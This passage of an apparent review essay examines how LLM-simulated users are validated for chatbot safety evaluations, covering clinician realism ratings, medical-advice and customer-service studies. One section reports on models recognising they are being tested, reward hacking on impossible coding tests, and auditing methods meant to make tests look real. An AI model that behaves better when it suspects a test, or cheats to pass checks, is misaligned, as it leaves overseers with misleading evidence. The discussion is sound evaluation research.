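However, the models tested by Liu and colleagues recognised most of the classic studies and still failed to behave like the participants. They may have known the average result without being able to produce the varied individual responses that make up that average.

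Because a model may recall its training data, a match between simulated and real people is less informative than a mismatch. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) had six models simulate how particular people changed their opinions after reading publicly available comments. If the training data included the comments and people's reactions to them, that should have made the simulated people more like the real ones. Recall could therefore explain the similarities, but it is a poor explanation for any remaining differences.

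This weakens the developer's check. Researchers have probably published any pattern they already know about, such as people's greater readiness to follow confident advice, and the simulator may have been trained on the publication. A better check would use a situation new to the model. Hullman and colleagues cite a review in which only one of 53 studies compared a model's predictions with human responses to new scenarios.

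### The Mechanism Plausibility Scale

Zhao and colleagues propose a scale for how much a simulation contributes to an explanation. It has four components: the simulation (S), a target pattern (T), the modeller's intent (I) and evidence (E). A model moves up a level with each component it adds, in that order. Their running example is a simulated social network whose users are language-model agents.

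At Level 0, researchers run a simulation without having decided what they want it to reproduce. They only watch the agents post, reply and share.

At Level 1 the researchers add a target, polarization, which they define as a certain clustering of sentiment scores over time. They adjust the simulation until this clustering appears, and human annotators find the posts believable. This shows that such agents can polarize, and the researchers might even be able to forecast polarization on similar platforms. But they can't tell whether the polarization comes from the prompts, the network, the recommendation algorithm or some combination.

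Level 2 adds intent, meaning a hypothesis about the cause and a statement of which parts of the simulation represent which parts of the world. The researchers propose that users engage with posts they agree with and that the feed amplifies this by promoting popular posts. Switching off the feed's algorithm now makes sense as a test, because the result could show that the hypothesis is wrong.

At Level 3, the researchers support the model with evidence. They take the agents' initial opinions from a regional survey, copy a real platform's documented ranking algorithm, and find that weakening it reduces polarization, as earlier studies of real users would suggest. More and better evidence moves a model further along Level 3, towards an unreachable "Level Ω" at which every mechanism is known.

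The scale separates questions that are easy to confuse, but a high level doesn't mean a model is right. Zhao and colleagues place the Anasazi model at Level 3 because of its evidence on harvests, nutrition and household size. Yet opposite rules for choosing a plot fit the valley's history about equally well. A model can therefore reach the top level on good evidence about the land, even with hardly any evidence about how people made their decisions.

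The scale is also hard to apply. When two reviewers used it to rate 15 papers, their agreement was only 0.207, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With clearer instructions, agreement was 0.503 for claims about individual agents but still only 0.255 for claims about the simulated society. One reason was that many papers used evidence about individual agents to support claims about the society. Zhao and colleagues turned the scale into a checklist, which is probably the best way to use it.

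In the medical chatbot example, the developer's simulation consists of the patient profiles, the simulator, the chatbot and the judge. It has a target if the developer has defined what counts as following bad advice, such as the patient writing that she will stop taking her tablets. With that target, the simulation resembles a Level 1 model but does not strictly meet even that standard, because a Level 1 model has to reproduce the target pattern and the developer does not know how often real patients stop.

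For Level 2, the developer would need a hypothesis about why patients follow the advice, perhaps that a confident tone makes them think the chatbot understands their case. The claim that the simulator represents the patient is too vague to test. The SimAI method of Li and colleagues comes closer, because it specifies a network of causes for each simulated person. For Level 3, the developer would need evidence about how real patients respond. Taking ages and diagnoses from hospital records would make the personas more representative, but would not show that a real 70-year-old with a given diagnosis responds as the simulated one does.

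### "Too human to model"

Better language models might seem certain to make better simulations. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, argue that for explaining social patterns, lifelike agents can be a disadvantage. Their thought experiment starts from the Bass diffusion model, which economists and marketers use to describe how a new product spreads:

f(t) = [p + qF(t)][1 − F(t)]

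F(t) is the share of people who have already adopted the product, and f(t) is the share who adopt it now. The parameter p is the influence of advertising, and q is the influence of other people. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.15, 1% adopt in the first year. Once half the population has the product, the adoption rate is (0.01 + 0.075) × 0.5, or 4.25% a year. Changing q shows how word of mouth affects the curve.

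Zeng and colleagues then imagine rebuilding the model with 100 language-model consumers, including Novy, who loves gadgets, and Stony, who distrusts them. The first difficulty is that a step in the Bass model is often a year, but a conversation takes minutes, so either one chat has to represent a year of changing opinions or the agents have to talk for simulated decades.

If the personas talk only once a year, the modeller has to keep them on topic and limit the number of turns, which removes some of the spontaneity that was the reason for using a language model. Telling Stony to buy once enough friends have done so would make the conversations unnecessary, because that is a written rule.

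Stony must also stay in character, yet change over the years as a real sceptic might. The product can't spread to people like him if he never changes his mind, but one enthusiastic remark from Novy shouldn't be enough to change it, because then his profile would have had no effect on his behaviour.

The simulation produces thousands of conversations and an adoption curve. If the curve is too steep, the modeller has no q to adjust. They can rewrite the prompts or the memory system, but may not know which change mattered or why. Zeng and colleagues call this an uncanny valley, because the agents are too detailed to clarify a mechanism but not human enough to be convincing substitutes for people.

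Nobody has built the model in the polarization example, and the argument probably understates how much a modeller can vary. Researchers could switch off the feed's algorithm even if they didn't understand how the agents work. They would learn about the feed's effects, but not why users respond to it as they do.

The objection also has much less force against simulated users. Zeng and colleagues think language-model agents are well suited to settings where conversations unfold in natural time, wording matters and roles stay stable, such as clinical role-play and persuasion. A ten-turn conversation with a medical chatbot fits this description. They rate the agents as weak for explanation but mixed for prediction, because the agents can sometimes predict what an individual will do when the situation is well defined and the options are few.

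### Explaining a pattern and standing in for people

A simulation can explain a pattern well but be a poor stand-in for people, or the reverse. Explaining a pattern means identifying what produces it, whereas a stand-in has to give the result that people would have given, closely enough for the purpose.

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a barometer, which helps to predict the weather but does not cause it. Similarly, if a simulator's patients followed bad advice exactly as often as real patients in every trial anyone ran, a developer could use the simulator to estimate how often real patients would follow bad advice in similar conditions, even if the simulated patients had entirely different reasons.

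A good explanation may also predict poorly. Schelling's model can't forecast which streets will change next. A psychologist might know why patients misread dosage instructions but be unable to predict how many will do so next month, because that depends on who uses the chatbot and how tired they are.

Prediction can depend on explanation when conditions change. According to Zhao and colleagues, a predictive model without a plausible mechanism is usually reliable only as far as someone has checked it against real outcomes. If the developer adds a warning to the chatbot's answers, the earlier match with real patients doesn't cover the answers with the warning. The developer then needs either new human data or a reason to think simulated patients respond to warnings as real ones do, and such a reason would be part of an explanation.

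So Epstein's standard does not justify trusting the developer's count, because the developer needs a stand-in, not an explanation.

### Five claims an evaluation might make

How good the stand-in has to be depends on the claim.

| Claim | What the simulated users must get right | Human data needed |
|---|---|---|
| This failure can occur | they write something a person could write | none, if the transcript is plausible |
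| System A is safer than system B | their errors do not change the ranking | enough to check the ranking |
| Harm occurs at this rate | who the users are, what they write and what they do next | real users and outcomes |
| This safeguard will reduce it | how people respond to the change | ideally an experiment with and without it |
| This is why it happens | the reasons for the behaviour | evidence about those reasons |

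Comparing two systems requires less accuracy than estimating a failure rate, because an error that affects both systems equally doesn't change their ranking. But errors often affect them unequally. Suppose system A gives bad advice to 2% of users who describe their symptoms plainly and to 20% of those who keep asking for reassurance, while system B gives it to 8% of both groups. If one in ten real users keeps asking for reassurance, A fails 3.8% of the time and is safer than B. If half the simulated users do, A fails 11% of the time and looks more dangerous, even if every simulated message is realistic.

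For a rate of harm, the developer needs three quantities for each kind of user k:

rate of harm = Σₖ wₖ fₖ aₖ

Here wₖ is the share of conversations that come from such users, fₖ is how often the chatbot gives them bad advice, and aₖ is how often they act on it and come to harm. Simulation is best at estimating fₖ because it uses the real chatbot, though the simulated messages still have to resemble those of real users. The shares have to come from usage data, and aₖ has to be measured in people. If the chatbot gives bad advice in 10% of conversations, and 5% of the users who get it act on it and come to harm, the rate of harm is 0.5%. If half of them do, the rate is 5%. Simulated users that agree too easily could produce an estimate of 5% when the true rate is 0.5%.

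The claim that a safeguard works has two parts, that it changes the chatbot's answers and that people then behave differently. The developer can test the first by running the same simulated users with and without the safeguard. The second is harder to establish because a simulated patient may read and obey every warning, whereas real patients skim and may rephrase the question until the warning goes away.

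Liu and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about choosing between safeguards in this way. They compared effect sizes in their simulated experiments with those in the human ones. Some models got the overall scale about right, but the correlation between simulated and human effects was 0.31 or lower for every model and prompt design. The interventions with the largest effects on people were mostly not those with the largest simulated effects. These were different experiments rather than alternative versions of one warning, so the result may not apply exactly to choosing between safeguards. But a developer who tests five safeguards on simulated patients and picks the one with the largest effect is relying on the simulation to rank the effects correctly.

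Epstein's standard can matter for the last claim, about why harm happens, provided that the harm is a social pattern such as the spread of a false health rumour. Growing the pattern would then be a first step, but evidence about the mechanism would still be needed. Asking the simulated patient why she stopped taking her tablets isn't enough, because her answer may be just another plausible piece of text. Hullman and colleagues point to a growing body of research finding that language models' explanations of their own reasoning are fragile.

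### Failures and clean results

The claim that a failure can occur needs only one example. If the chatbot tells a simulated patient to stop taking insulin, then it can give that advice. The example is relevant to safety if some patient could write the same message, the developer tested the version and settings that the public uses, and the advice is dangerous, which a doctor can judge by reading the transcript. The simulator doesn't have to think like a patient, because the chatbot received only text, and it doesn't matter how few patients would write the same message.

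A failure counts for less if the simulated patient has drifted into obvious fiction, because the chatbot may be playing along. The transcript also shows only the chatbot's failure, not that anyone would follow its advice. But the developer has still found something to fix, and doesn't need to know how common it is.

Simulations can be useful in a similar way when they are wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe a year-long project in which a university's emergency team helped researchers design evacuation simulations. The team doubted the simulations' predictions, but noticing the errors led them to list concerns they had not written down, such as wheelchair ramps.

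A test that finds no failures is much weaker evidence. Suppose the developer runs 300 conversations and none fails. If they were a random sample of real conversations, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰, where r is the true failure rate. That chance falls to about 5% when r reaches 1%, so the developer could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 1%. For a chatbot with a million conversations a day, that still allows almost 10,000 failures daily.

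But simulated conversations are not a random sample of real ones, so the limit applies only to the kinds of conversation the simulator produces. If 5% of real users write in a way that the simulator never does, perhaps in fragments or in two languages at once, the chatbot could fail with all of them yet show no failures in a million simulated conversations. The chatbot may also have behaved well because it detected that it was being tested.

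Simulated users who push harder than real ones can make a passing result more informative. A chatbot that refuses to recommend a crash diet after ten turns of pleading will probably also refuse someone who asks once. This reasoning works only for the kind of pressure the simulator applies. The same chatbot may still fail a user who doesn't plead but mentions, while asking for a recipe, that she has not eaten since Tuesday.

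## Evidence that simulated users look real

To show that a chatbot can fail, a developer needs only simulated messages that a person could have written. Evaluators often check this by asking people, or another language model, whether the simulated users seem human. The strength of this evidence depends on who judges, what they see, and whether they have real examples for comparison.

### A simulation that outranked people

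In *Generative Agents* (2023), an influential early test, Park and colleagues filled a virtual town with 25 characters run by a language model. The system stored each character's memories, retrieved those that seemed relevant, drew broader conclusions from them ("reflection") and planned the character's day. After two simulated days, the researchers interviewed the characters, asking, for example, what they would do if their breakfast were burning.

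Park and colleagues collected five answers to each question, one from the full system and three from versions with some or all of these abilities switched off. The fifth came from a human crowdworker who watched a replay of the character's life, looked through its memories and answered in its voice. A hundred people recruited online ranked the answers by believability. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a system for rating video-game players in which a higher score means winning more comparisons.

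| Who answered | Believability score |
|---|---|
| full system | 29.89 |
| system without reflection | 26.88 |
| system without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| crowdworker playing the character | 22.95 |
| system without memories, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

The full system easily beat the crowdworkers, who did not do significantly better than a model with no access to the character's past. But the crowdworkers were playing a character whose life they had just watched, rather than answering as themselves. Park and colleagues wanted only a basic level of human performance for comparison, and a novelist or an actor might have beaten the system. They checked one answer from each worker, mainly for coherence, and had other workers redo four sets of answers.

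The ranking also doesn't measure accuracy. A copy can be more believable than the original, because real people are sometimes vague, forgetful or inconsistent, but it can't be more accurate. Park and colleagues had invented the characters, so there was no original to compare them with.

Park and colleagues also noticed that the winning system's characters were too polite and cooperative, possibly because of the training that teaches language models to follow instructions. One character, Isabella, was planning a Valentine's Day party, and the others suggested a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. These ideas didn't fit her interests, but she rarely said no, and when someone later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Simulated patients who agree this readily would inflate a developer's estimate of harm, and the developer couldn't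 detect the problem from a high believability score.

### What researchers accept as validation

Many later researchers also relied on impressions. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact with each other. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective assessments, and 22 used them as their primary validation. In the preprint, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), they make the stronger claim that subjective validation was the only primary technique in those 22.

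"Subjective" here includes both ratings and cases where researchers look at the result and argue that it resembles something familiar, such as an echo chamber. Fourteen of the studies used ratings by experts, crowdworkers or language models, mostly as a main technique. One person classified all the studies. The review also left out simulations whose agents don't affect each other, so the proportions may differ for simulated users who talk only to a chatbot.

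The same objections to such ratings apply in either case. Untrained people are bad at recognising text written by AI, and crowdworkers may use a language model to do the rating. Larooij and Törnberg point out that researchers can also make the test easy to pass by showing judges a single text and asking whether a human wrote it, instead of showing it beside a real one. In direct comparisons, simulated conversations tend to be longer, more polite and more articulate than real ones.

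Some researchers use a language model as the judge. In *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024), GPT-4 read a character's schedule, in which she brushed her teeth, packed her bag and drove to a café, and rated it from 1 ("most like an AI") to 5 ("most like a human"). When rating dialogue, it considered features such as thanks, offers of help, contractions and small typing errors. These affect how the text reads but are weak evidence of what a person would do. Some studies have found that models rate about as well as people, which Larooij and Törnberg take as a warning about untrained human judges rather than a reason to trust the models.

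They recommend aiming for "operational validity", meaning that a simulation's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. If researchers simulate a social network to learn how a recommendation algorithm affects it, they should check when the simulated users share a post and how they respond to what they see, because the style of the posts hardly matters. Likewise, the developer of the medical chatbot should compare how often simulated and real patients question advice, ignore it or act on it.

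### Clinicians as judges

Three teams that evaluate how chatbots handle mental health asked clinicians, who should be harder to fool than crowdworkers, about the realism of simulated users. Weilnhammer and colleagues built simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities from 30 profiles and used them to test nine chatbots. Doctors rated how realistic these users were. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had clinicians rate the realism of the simulated users in VERA-MH, the suicide-risk benchmark. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, used clinicians' ratings to choose a simulator to play teenagers aged 13 to 17.

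| Evaluation | Judges of realism | What they read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 27 doctors | one user message and the chatbot's reply | average 4.15 out of 5 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 5 mental-health clinicians | a whole conversation | average 3.43 out of 5 for the user's presentation, 2.89 for communication style |
| Mock and colleagues | 4 clinicians | a whole conversation from one of two simulators | chosen simulator "very realistic" in 7 of 12 ratings |

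None of these clinicians compared the simulated messages with real ones. Their ratings are evidence that a person could have written the messages, but much weaker evidence that patients usually write this way, since clinicians probably see very little of what patients type to chatbots.

Weilnhammer and colleagues asked the doctors whether they could imagine a real person sending the simulated users' messages to a chatbot. Only 1% of the ratings were "clearly artificial", and 80% fell into the two most realistic categories. Ten of the 27 doctors gave a specialty, and none of the ten was a psychiatrist. A Claude model also gave an average realism rating of 8.15 out of 10, but another Claude model had played the users.

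The doctors read one exchange at a time, so they could not notice when a simulated user kept making the same point. The clinicians in the VERA-MH study found repetition the least realistic feature of the simulated users. This may be one reason they gave lower ratings than the doctors did, although the two studies also used different simulators and asked different questions. Bentley and colleagues have since given the VERA-MH simulators a memory of what they said earlier, which seems to reduce the repetition.

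Scores also varied with the model playing the user. On communication style, simulated users averaged 3.21 with Gemini 3, 2.90 with GPT-5, and 2.52 with Claude Opus 4.1. The samples were small, so the order may not be reliable.

### Believable users can give different results

An experiment by Weilnhammer and colleagues shows why believable messages are not enough to estimate how often a chatbot fails. They found the first clearly concerning reply in each conversation and had a language model rewrite the user message just before it. The model was told to put less pressure on the chatbot but keep the same person, tone and realism. The chatbot's replies to the rewritten messages were much less concerning on average.

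The two messages may be equally realistic, so no realism rating can show which kind real patients send more often.

Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "clinically meaningful risk floor", though they say they did not calibrate their profiles to real patients. The phrase is reasonable if it means that chatbots probably have other failures that the simulated users never drew out. But the researchers also write that even a modest floor per conversation matters when millions of people use chatbots, which makes the floor sound like a minimum frequency of failure. Their results do not establish a minimum frequency, because the simulator was meant to provoke failures.

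The choice of simulator may also affect comparisons between chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for concerning behaviour, 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 10. Because Claude models had also played the users and judged the conversations, Weilnhammer and colleagues retested Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still below the 3.02 of the runner-up, GPT-5. They conclude that using models from the same family did not cause Claude's lead. However, GPT-5's score came from the original set-up. Checking the ranking properly would require testing all nine chatbots in the second set-up.

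### Whether a simulated user fits the profile

A simulated user can be believable without matching its assigned profile. The ten VERA-MH profiles differ in the user's suicide risk and in how openly the user talks about it. Bentley and colleagues asked clinicians to judge both from the conversation and compared their answers with the simulator's instructions.

Clinicians' ratings of risk matched the level specified in the profile 71.6% of the time. Nearly all of the 59 mismatches were by one level, and in 53 the clinician saw less risk than the profile specified. Ratings of openness matched only 36.5% of the time, when random guessing among the three levels would match about a third of the time. Some of the openness mismatches may be due to clinicians having different ideas of what counts as moderate openness. But a developer could not safely use the profiles to test whether a chatbot misses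 warning signs from guarded users, because many of the simulated users who were meant to be guarded may not have been.

This is a serious problem for a suicide-risk benchmark, since guarded users are the hardest to recognise. A realism rating would not have revealed it, because a user can be realistic at any level of openness.

Mock and colleagues deal with this by controlling how the simulated teenager responds at a particular moment. They run a conversation until the chatbot asks about something the teenager has not revealed, suggests outside help, or refuses a request. They then copy the conversation and continue each copy with a different response from the teenager. For example, she might accept a refusal in one copy and push back in another. When the response concerns disclosure, an automated check confirms that she responded as instructed.

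When the simulated teenager pushed back, chatbots without special instructions about teenage users failed more often, by 11.8 percentage points on mental-health diagnosis and 9.7 on medication advice. For example, a chatbot first declines to diagnose the teenager but does so when she insists. The comparison has good internal validity because everything before the teenager's response is identical. It also requires little of the simulator, which only has to push back roughly as some real teenagers do, but it can't measure how many teenagers do so.

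Mock and colleagues ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots and report an overall failure rate of 43.3%, which fell to 24.9% when the chatbots had instructions about teenage users. They count a chatbot as failing a safety criterion in a scenario if it fails in any copy of that scenario, so more copies mean more chances to fail. The rates are therefore not the share of conversations that go wrong. The drop between them is still informative, because the chatbots faced the same scenarios both times.

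The evidence that the simulator is realistic is thin. Clinicians called GPT-5.6 Terra's portrayal of a teenager "very realistic" in 7 of 12 ratings and GPT-5.4 Mini's in 4 of 12, without knowing which model they were rating. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 40% of the time. The clinicians also knew that every conversation was simulated. No teenagers checked the messages. Clinicians with experience of adolescents know how teenagers talk to clinicians, but teenagers are probably better judges of how their friends would write to a chatbot.

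### The model under test as a judge of realism

Simulated users also have to seem real to the model under test, which may behave better if it detects a test. Some may pass as real to a doctor but not to a language model, which was trained on far more text written by other models than a doctor has read.

Anthropic distinguishes between two sources of suspicion. Some clues are unavoidable because they are part of the scenario. For example, testing whether a model will misuse confidential information requires giving it some. Other clues are avoidable, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a software tool that gives inconsistent results. The realism filter and the rewritten instructions in Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, target the avoidable ones.

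These changes made Claude models much less likely to remark that they were in a test, but most of the models Anthropic tested misbehaved about as often as before. The main exception was that several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. From the transcripts, Anthropic's researchers concluded that this was probably because some models missed the opportunities for misconduct, which now came later and among more routine detail. A model that behaves better in a more realistic test may therefore only have missed the chance to misbehave.

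Counting remarks about tests has an obvious weakness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, therefore used a different measure. They show a judge model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and ask which is the test. They repeat this with many real transcripts. The realism win rate is

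W = k / N

where N is the number of pairs and k is the number in which the judge mistakes the audit for the real conversation. A judge that could not tell them apart would give a win rate of about 50%.

Kissane and colleagues applied this to audits of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The auditing model asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix some code to pass a test, and told it not to modify the tests. The test was impossible to pass honestly. Normally the auditing model has to invent everything else, including the code, the software tools and the standing instructions for the model under test. When the researchers supplied real ones, the average win rate over 50 audits rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

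### When realism improves but behaviour stays the same

The simplest explanation is that recognising the test never affected whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. If so, the less realistic audits were good enough for this purpose. But the model may still have recognised most of the tests, since 32.8% is well below 50%. Kissane and colleagues suggest that models might change their behaviour only when they are more than 99% sure whether they are in a test.

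The win rate may also measure the wrong thing. The judge has a real transcript to compare with and its only task is to look for signs of a test, while the model under test has no such comparison and is working on the code. Some of the signs the judge found may never have influenced the model under test, and removing those would not change its behaviour.

The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Kissane and colleagues also did not measure how often the model cheats when real users give it impossible tests, so the unchanged rate may or may not be accurate. When they repeated the audits with an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, they found a slight increase in cheating, but the margins of error were large. A developer can therefore use the win rate to judge whether a test looks real, but needs data from real use to check the test's failure rate.

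The results may not carry over to simulated patients. Mostly the setting became more realistic, and Kissane and colleagues tried and failed to improve audits based on ordinary chat. A medical conversation has few tools or files to make realistic, and its realism depends almost entirely on what the user writes.

Judging realism with a model can make a safety evaluation worse. When Kissane and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the realism of real conversations, it sometimes confidently labelled them as tests. When they had it compare real conversations with each other, it rated those with harmful requests the least realistic and ordinary coding sessions the most realistic, with users in unusual or vulnerable situations in between. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A developer who discards every simulated user that such a judge rates unrealistic may discard the ones who most resemble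 people in trouble.

In a later method called critique refinement, the auditing model drafts a message or action, and the model under test acts as a critic and comments on how realistic it is. The auditing model then revises the draft, and the critic picks the more realistic version. This roughly tripled the realism win rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and halved how often models said they suspected they were in a test. The win rates remained below 50%.

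This time behaviour did change. Concerning behaviour increased slightly in the two Claude models and decreased slightly in GPT-5.5. The developers of the method noticed that the revised audits were less overt and more gradual. They suspect that this made the Claude models more likely to give in to pressure from the user, whereas GPT-5.5 faced less harmful scenarios. If they are right, the revisions changed how difficult the test was as well as how real it looked, so it is hard to say how much of the change in behaviour came from models no longer recognising a test.

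Making audits more realistic also takes computing that could be used in other ways. When the developers used a similar amount to give the auditing model more attempts instead, the most concerning of those attempts drew out worse behaviour than critique refinement did, even though the audits looked less real. More attempts may therefore be the better choice for a developer who is looking for failures, while realism matters more to one who has found none and wants to know whether to trust that result.

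### What real conversations add

Evaluators can use messages from real people, which avoids having to show that simulated users are believable. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses the chat logs of 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm connected with their chatbot use. It contains 589 conversation histories of up to about 20 messages. For each user message, the model under test receives the real conversation up to that point and writes a reply. A judge model then scores the reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or declaring romantic feelings for the user.

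The logs contain messages that people in this state wrote to a chatbot, including some that a judge might reject as implausible. They are also much longer than the simulated conversations, which end after 10 or 20 turns, so Moore and colleagues could test the effect of length. When they added 350 earlier messages to the history, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%, an increase that an evaluator running only ten-turn simulations would have missed.

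But the people in the logs were answering a different chatbot from the one being tested, as in OpenAI's tests with old ChatGPT conversations. Moore and colleagues score each new reply and then discard it. If the new model gently disagrees with a user who thinks the neighbours are spying on him, the test can't show whether he would have calmed down, argued, or closed the window and tried another chatbot.

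The new model also has to continue from the old model's replies, which by the tenth message have already endorsed the delusion several times. The test therefore shows whether the new model can recover from those mistakes, but not whether it would have made them itself.

Moore and colleagues chose conversations that contained the harmful behaviours, so the scores don't measure how often those behaviours occur either. This selection can also make newer models look more improved than they are. The original chatbots scored 86.2% for delusional behaviour, and every newly tested model scored lower. But one of those models was GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, and it scored only 50.3% when it answered the same messages again. When researchers select some of a chatbot's worst replies and let it try again, it will usually do better even if nothing about it has changed. GPT-5.4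 scored 15.6%, which is still a large improvement on GPT-4o's second attempt, the fairer comparison.

Privacy limits what other researchers can do with such logs. Eight members of Moore's team read the selected conversations to remove identifying details, which was feasible only because the conversations were short. The team has not released the longer histories, so outsiders can't repeat the test of length.

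A simulated user can respond to chatbot replies that don't appear in a log. Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first clearly concerning chatbot reply in simulated conversations with a safer one, then let the simulated user and the chatbot continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning on all five turns that the researchers tracked. They suggest that rewriting one early reply could make a conversation safer.

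That may be true, but it depends partly on how the user responds to the safer reply. A real person with a delusion might reject that reply and press harder, and only an experiment with real users can show how many would. The simulated user may have accepted it as easily as Isabella accepted the Shakespeare reading.

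## Experiments comparing simulated users with real users

The most direct way to find out how real users would respond is to run the same test with both simulated users and people, keeping the chatbot and the task the same. Three recent studies did this, one with medical advice and two with customer service. The people in these studies acted out a case or an errand that researchers had written, so the studies test whether a language model behaves as people do when both get the same brief. Matching that behaviour is probably easier than matching the behaviour of someone who is actually ill.

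### Patients who consult a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to respond to medical scenarios as if they were at home. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache on a night out. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

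The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They told it that it was a patient with no medical knowledge who had to assess the symptoms in the scenario with a chatbot's help. They also told it to use short, everyday language and not to invent symptoms. They ran each scenario ten times with each chatbot, for 300 conversations in total.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
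|---|---|---|
| chatbots alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| simulated patients with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| people with a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Participants missed the right answer at two stages. First, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations with people, partly because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added to it. Second, people had trouble choosing among the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were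 right, and the share was only slightly higher in participants' final lists, at 38.7%.

The simulated patients reproduced roughly half of the fall in naming conditions and none of the fall in choosing a course of action. They also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did, so ten runs of one model with one prompt seem closer to one patient repeated ten times than to ten patients. Real participants with the same scenario and chatbot could get very different results. Two of them described the same terrible headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

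A simulation with the wrong average could still be useful if simulated patients struggled with the same scenarios as people. To check this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line that predicts people's success in each scenario from the simulated patients' success. A slope of 1 means that when simulated patients score ten points higher on a scenario, people also tend to score ten points higher, while a slope of 0 means that the simulated score does not help to predict the human one. For choosing a course of action, the slopes were 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, in the same order.

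The low slopes for choosing a course of action are partly due to the all-or-nothing scores. If simulated patients score either 0% or 100%, and people score between 20% and 60%, the slope can't exceed 0.4 even if the simulation ranks the scenarios perfectly. This doesn't explain the near-zero slopes for naming conditions. But each line is fitted to only ten scenarios, and the margins of error are wide, from ±0.29 to ±0.51 for those three slopes.

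The study tested one simulator with one prompt, and its chatbots date from 2024, so it doesn't rule out a simulator that could match these participants. But the researchers took the prompt, with small changes, from what they considered the best existing work on simulated patients, so they weren't testing a weak version of the method.

### A failure the simulation did not grow

Epstein's slogan can count against a simulation but can't validate one. A simulation that doesn't reproduce a human failure can't explain it. Simulated patients chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbots did alone, so their behaviour can't explain why real people did worse.

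The participants never influenced each other, and their low success rates are tallies over separate conversations, so their failure is not an emergent social pattern in Epstein's strict sense. His reasoning still applies, because any model has to produce an outcome before it can explain how the outcome comes about. As with the simulated Anasazi households that never left the valley, a failure to reproduce the real outcome rules out only the version of the model that the researchers ran.

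Suppose the developer of the medical chatbot rewrites the prompt so that simulated patients leave out symptoms, and adjusts how many they leave out until only a third name a relevant condition. The simulation has now grown the failure, but that makes it only a candidate explanation, and it seems to be wrong. In Bean's transcripts, real participants left out symptoms and also chose badly among the chatbot's suggestions, whereas the simulated patients fail only because they leave out symptoms. The simulation would therefore predict that a chatbot that asked more questions would solve the whole problem and that clearer suggestions would not help, and both predictions would probably be wrong for real people.

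A simulation that misses the typical failure may still find others. In *SIM-UT* (2026), simulated users sent WhatsApp messages to triage chatbots, which advise people on how urgently they need care. In one conversation, a chatbot correctly treated a symptom as an emergency, but withdrew its advice after the simulated user played the symptom down without adding any medical information. Real people might well play down their symptoms too, since Bean's participants tended to underestimate how serious their cases were.

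### Customers who talk to an agent

The other two studies use tau-bench, which tests how an AI agent handles requests from customers of a shop or an airline. A customer might want to exchange a keyboard, for example, and the agent has to look up the order, follow the company's policy and make the change. In the standard version, a language model plays the customer. Tau-bench measures task success rather than safety. The agent succeeds if the company's database ends up exactly as it should and the agent has given the customer all the required information.

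*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. Over all 115 shop tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company could raise its agent's score by almost nine points this way without improving the agent. Some of the difference may arise because the newer model saw tau-bench in training, but that would not make the higher score more trustworthy.

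Seshadri and colleagues then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer. They chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, which they defined by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. They measured the gap between people and simulated customers with a calibration error:

calibration error = Σᵢ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

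For difficulty level i, hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the level's share of the human conversations. The error is zero if the two success rates match at every level.

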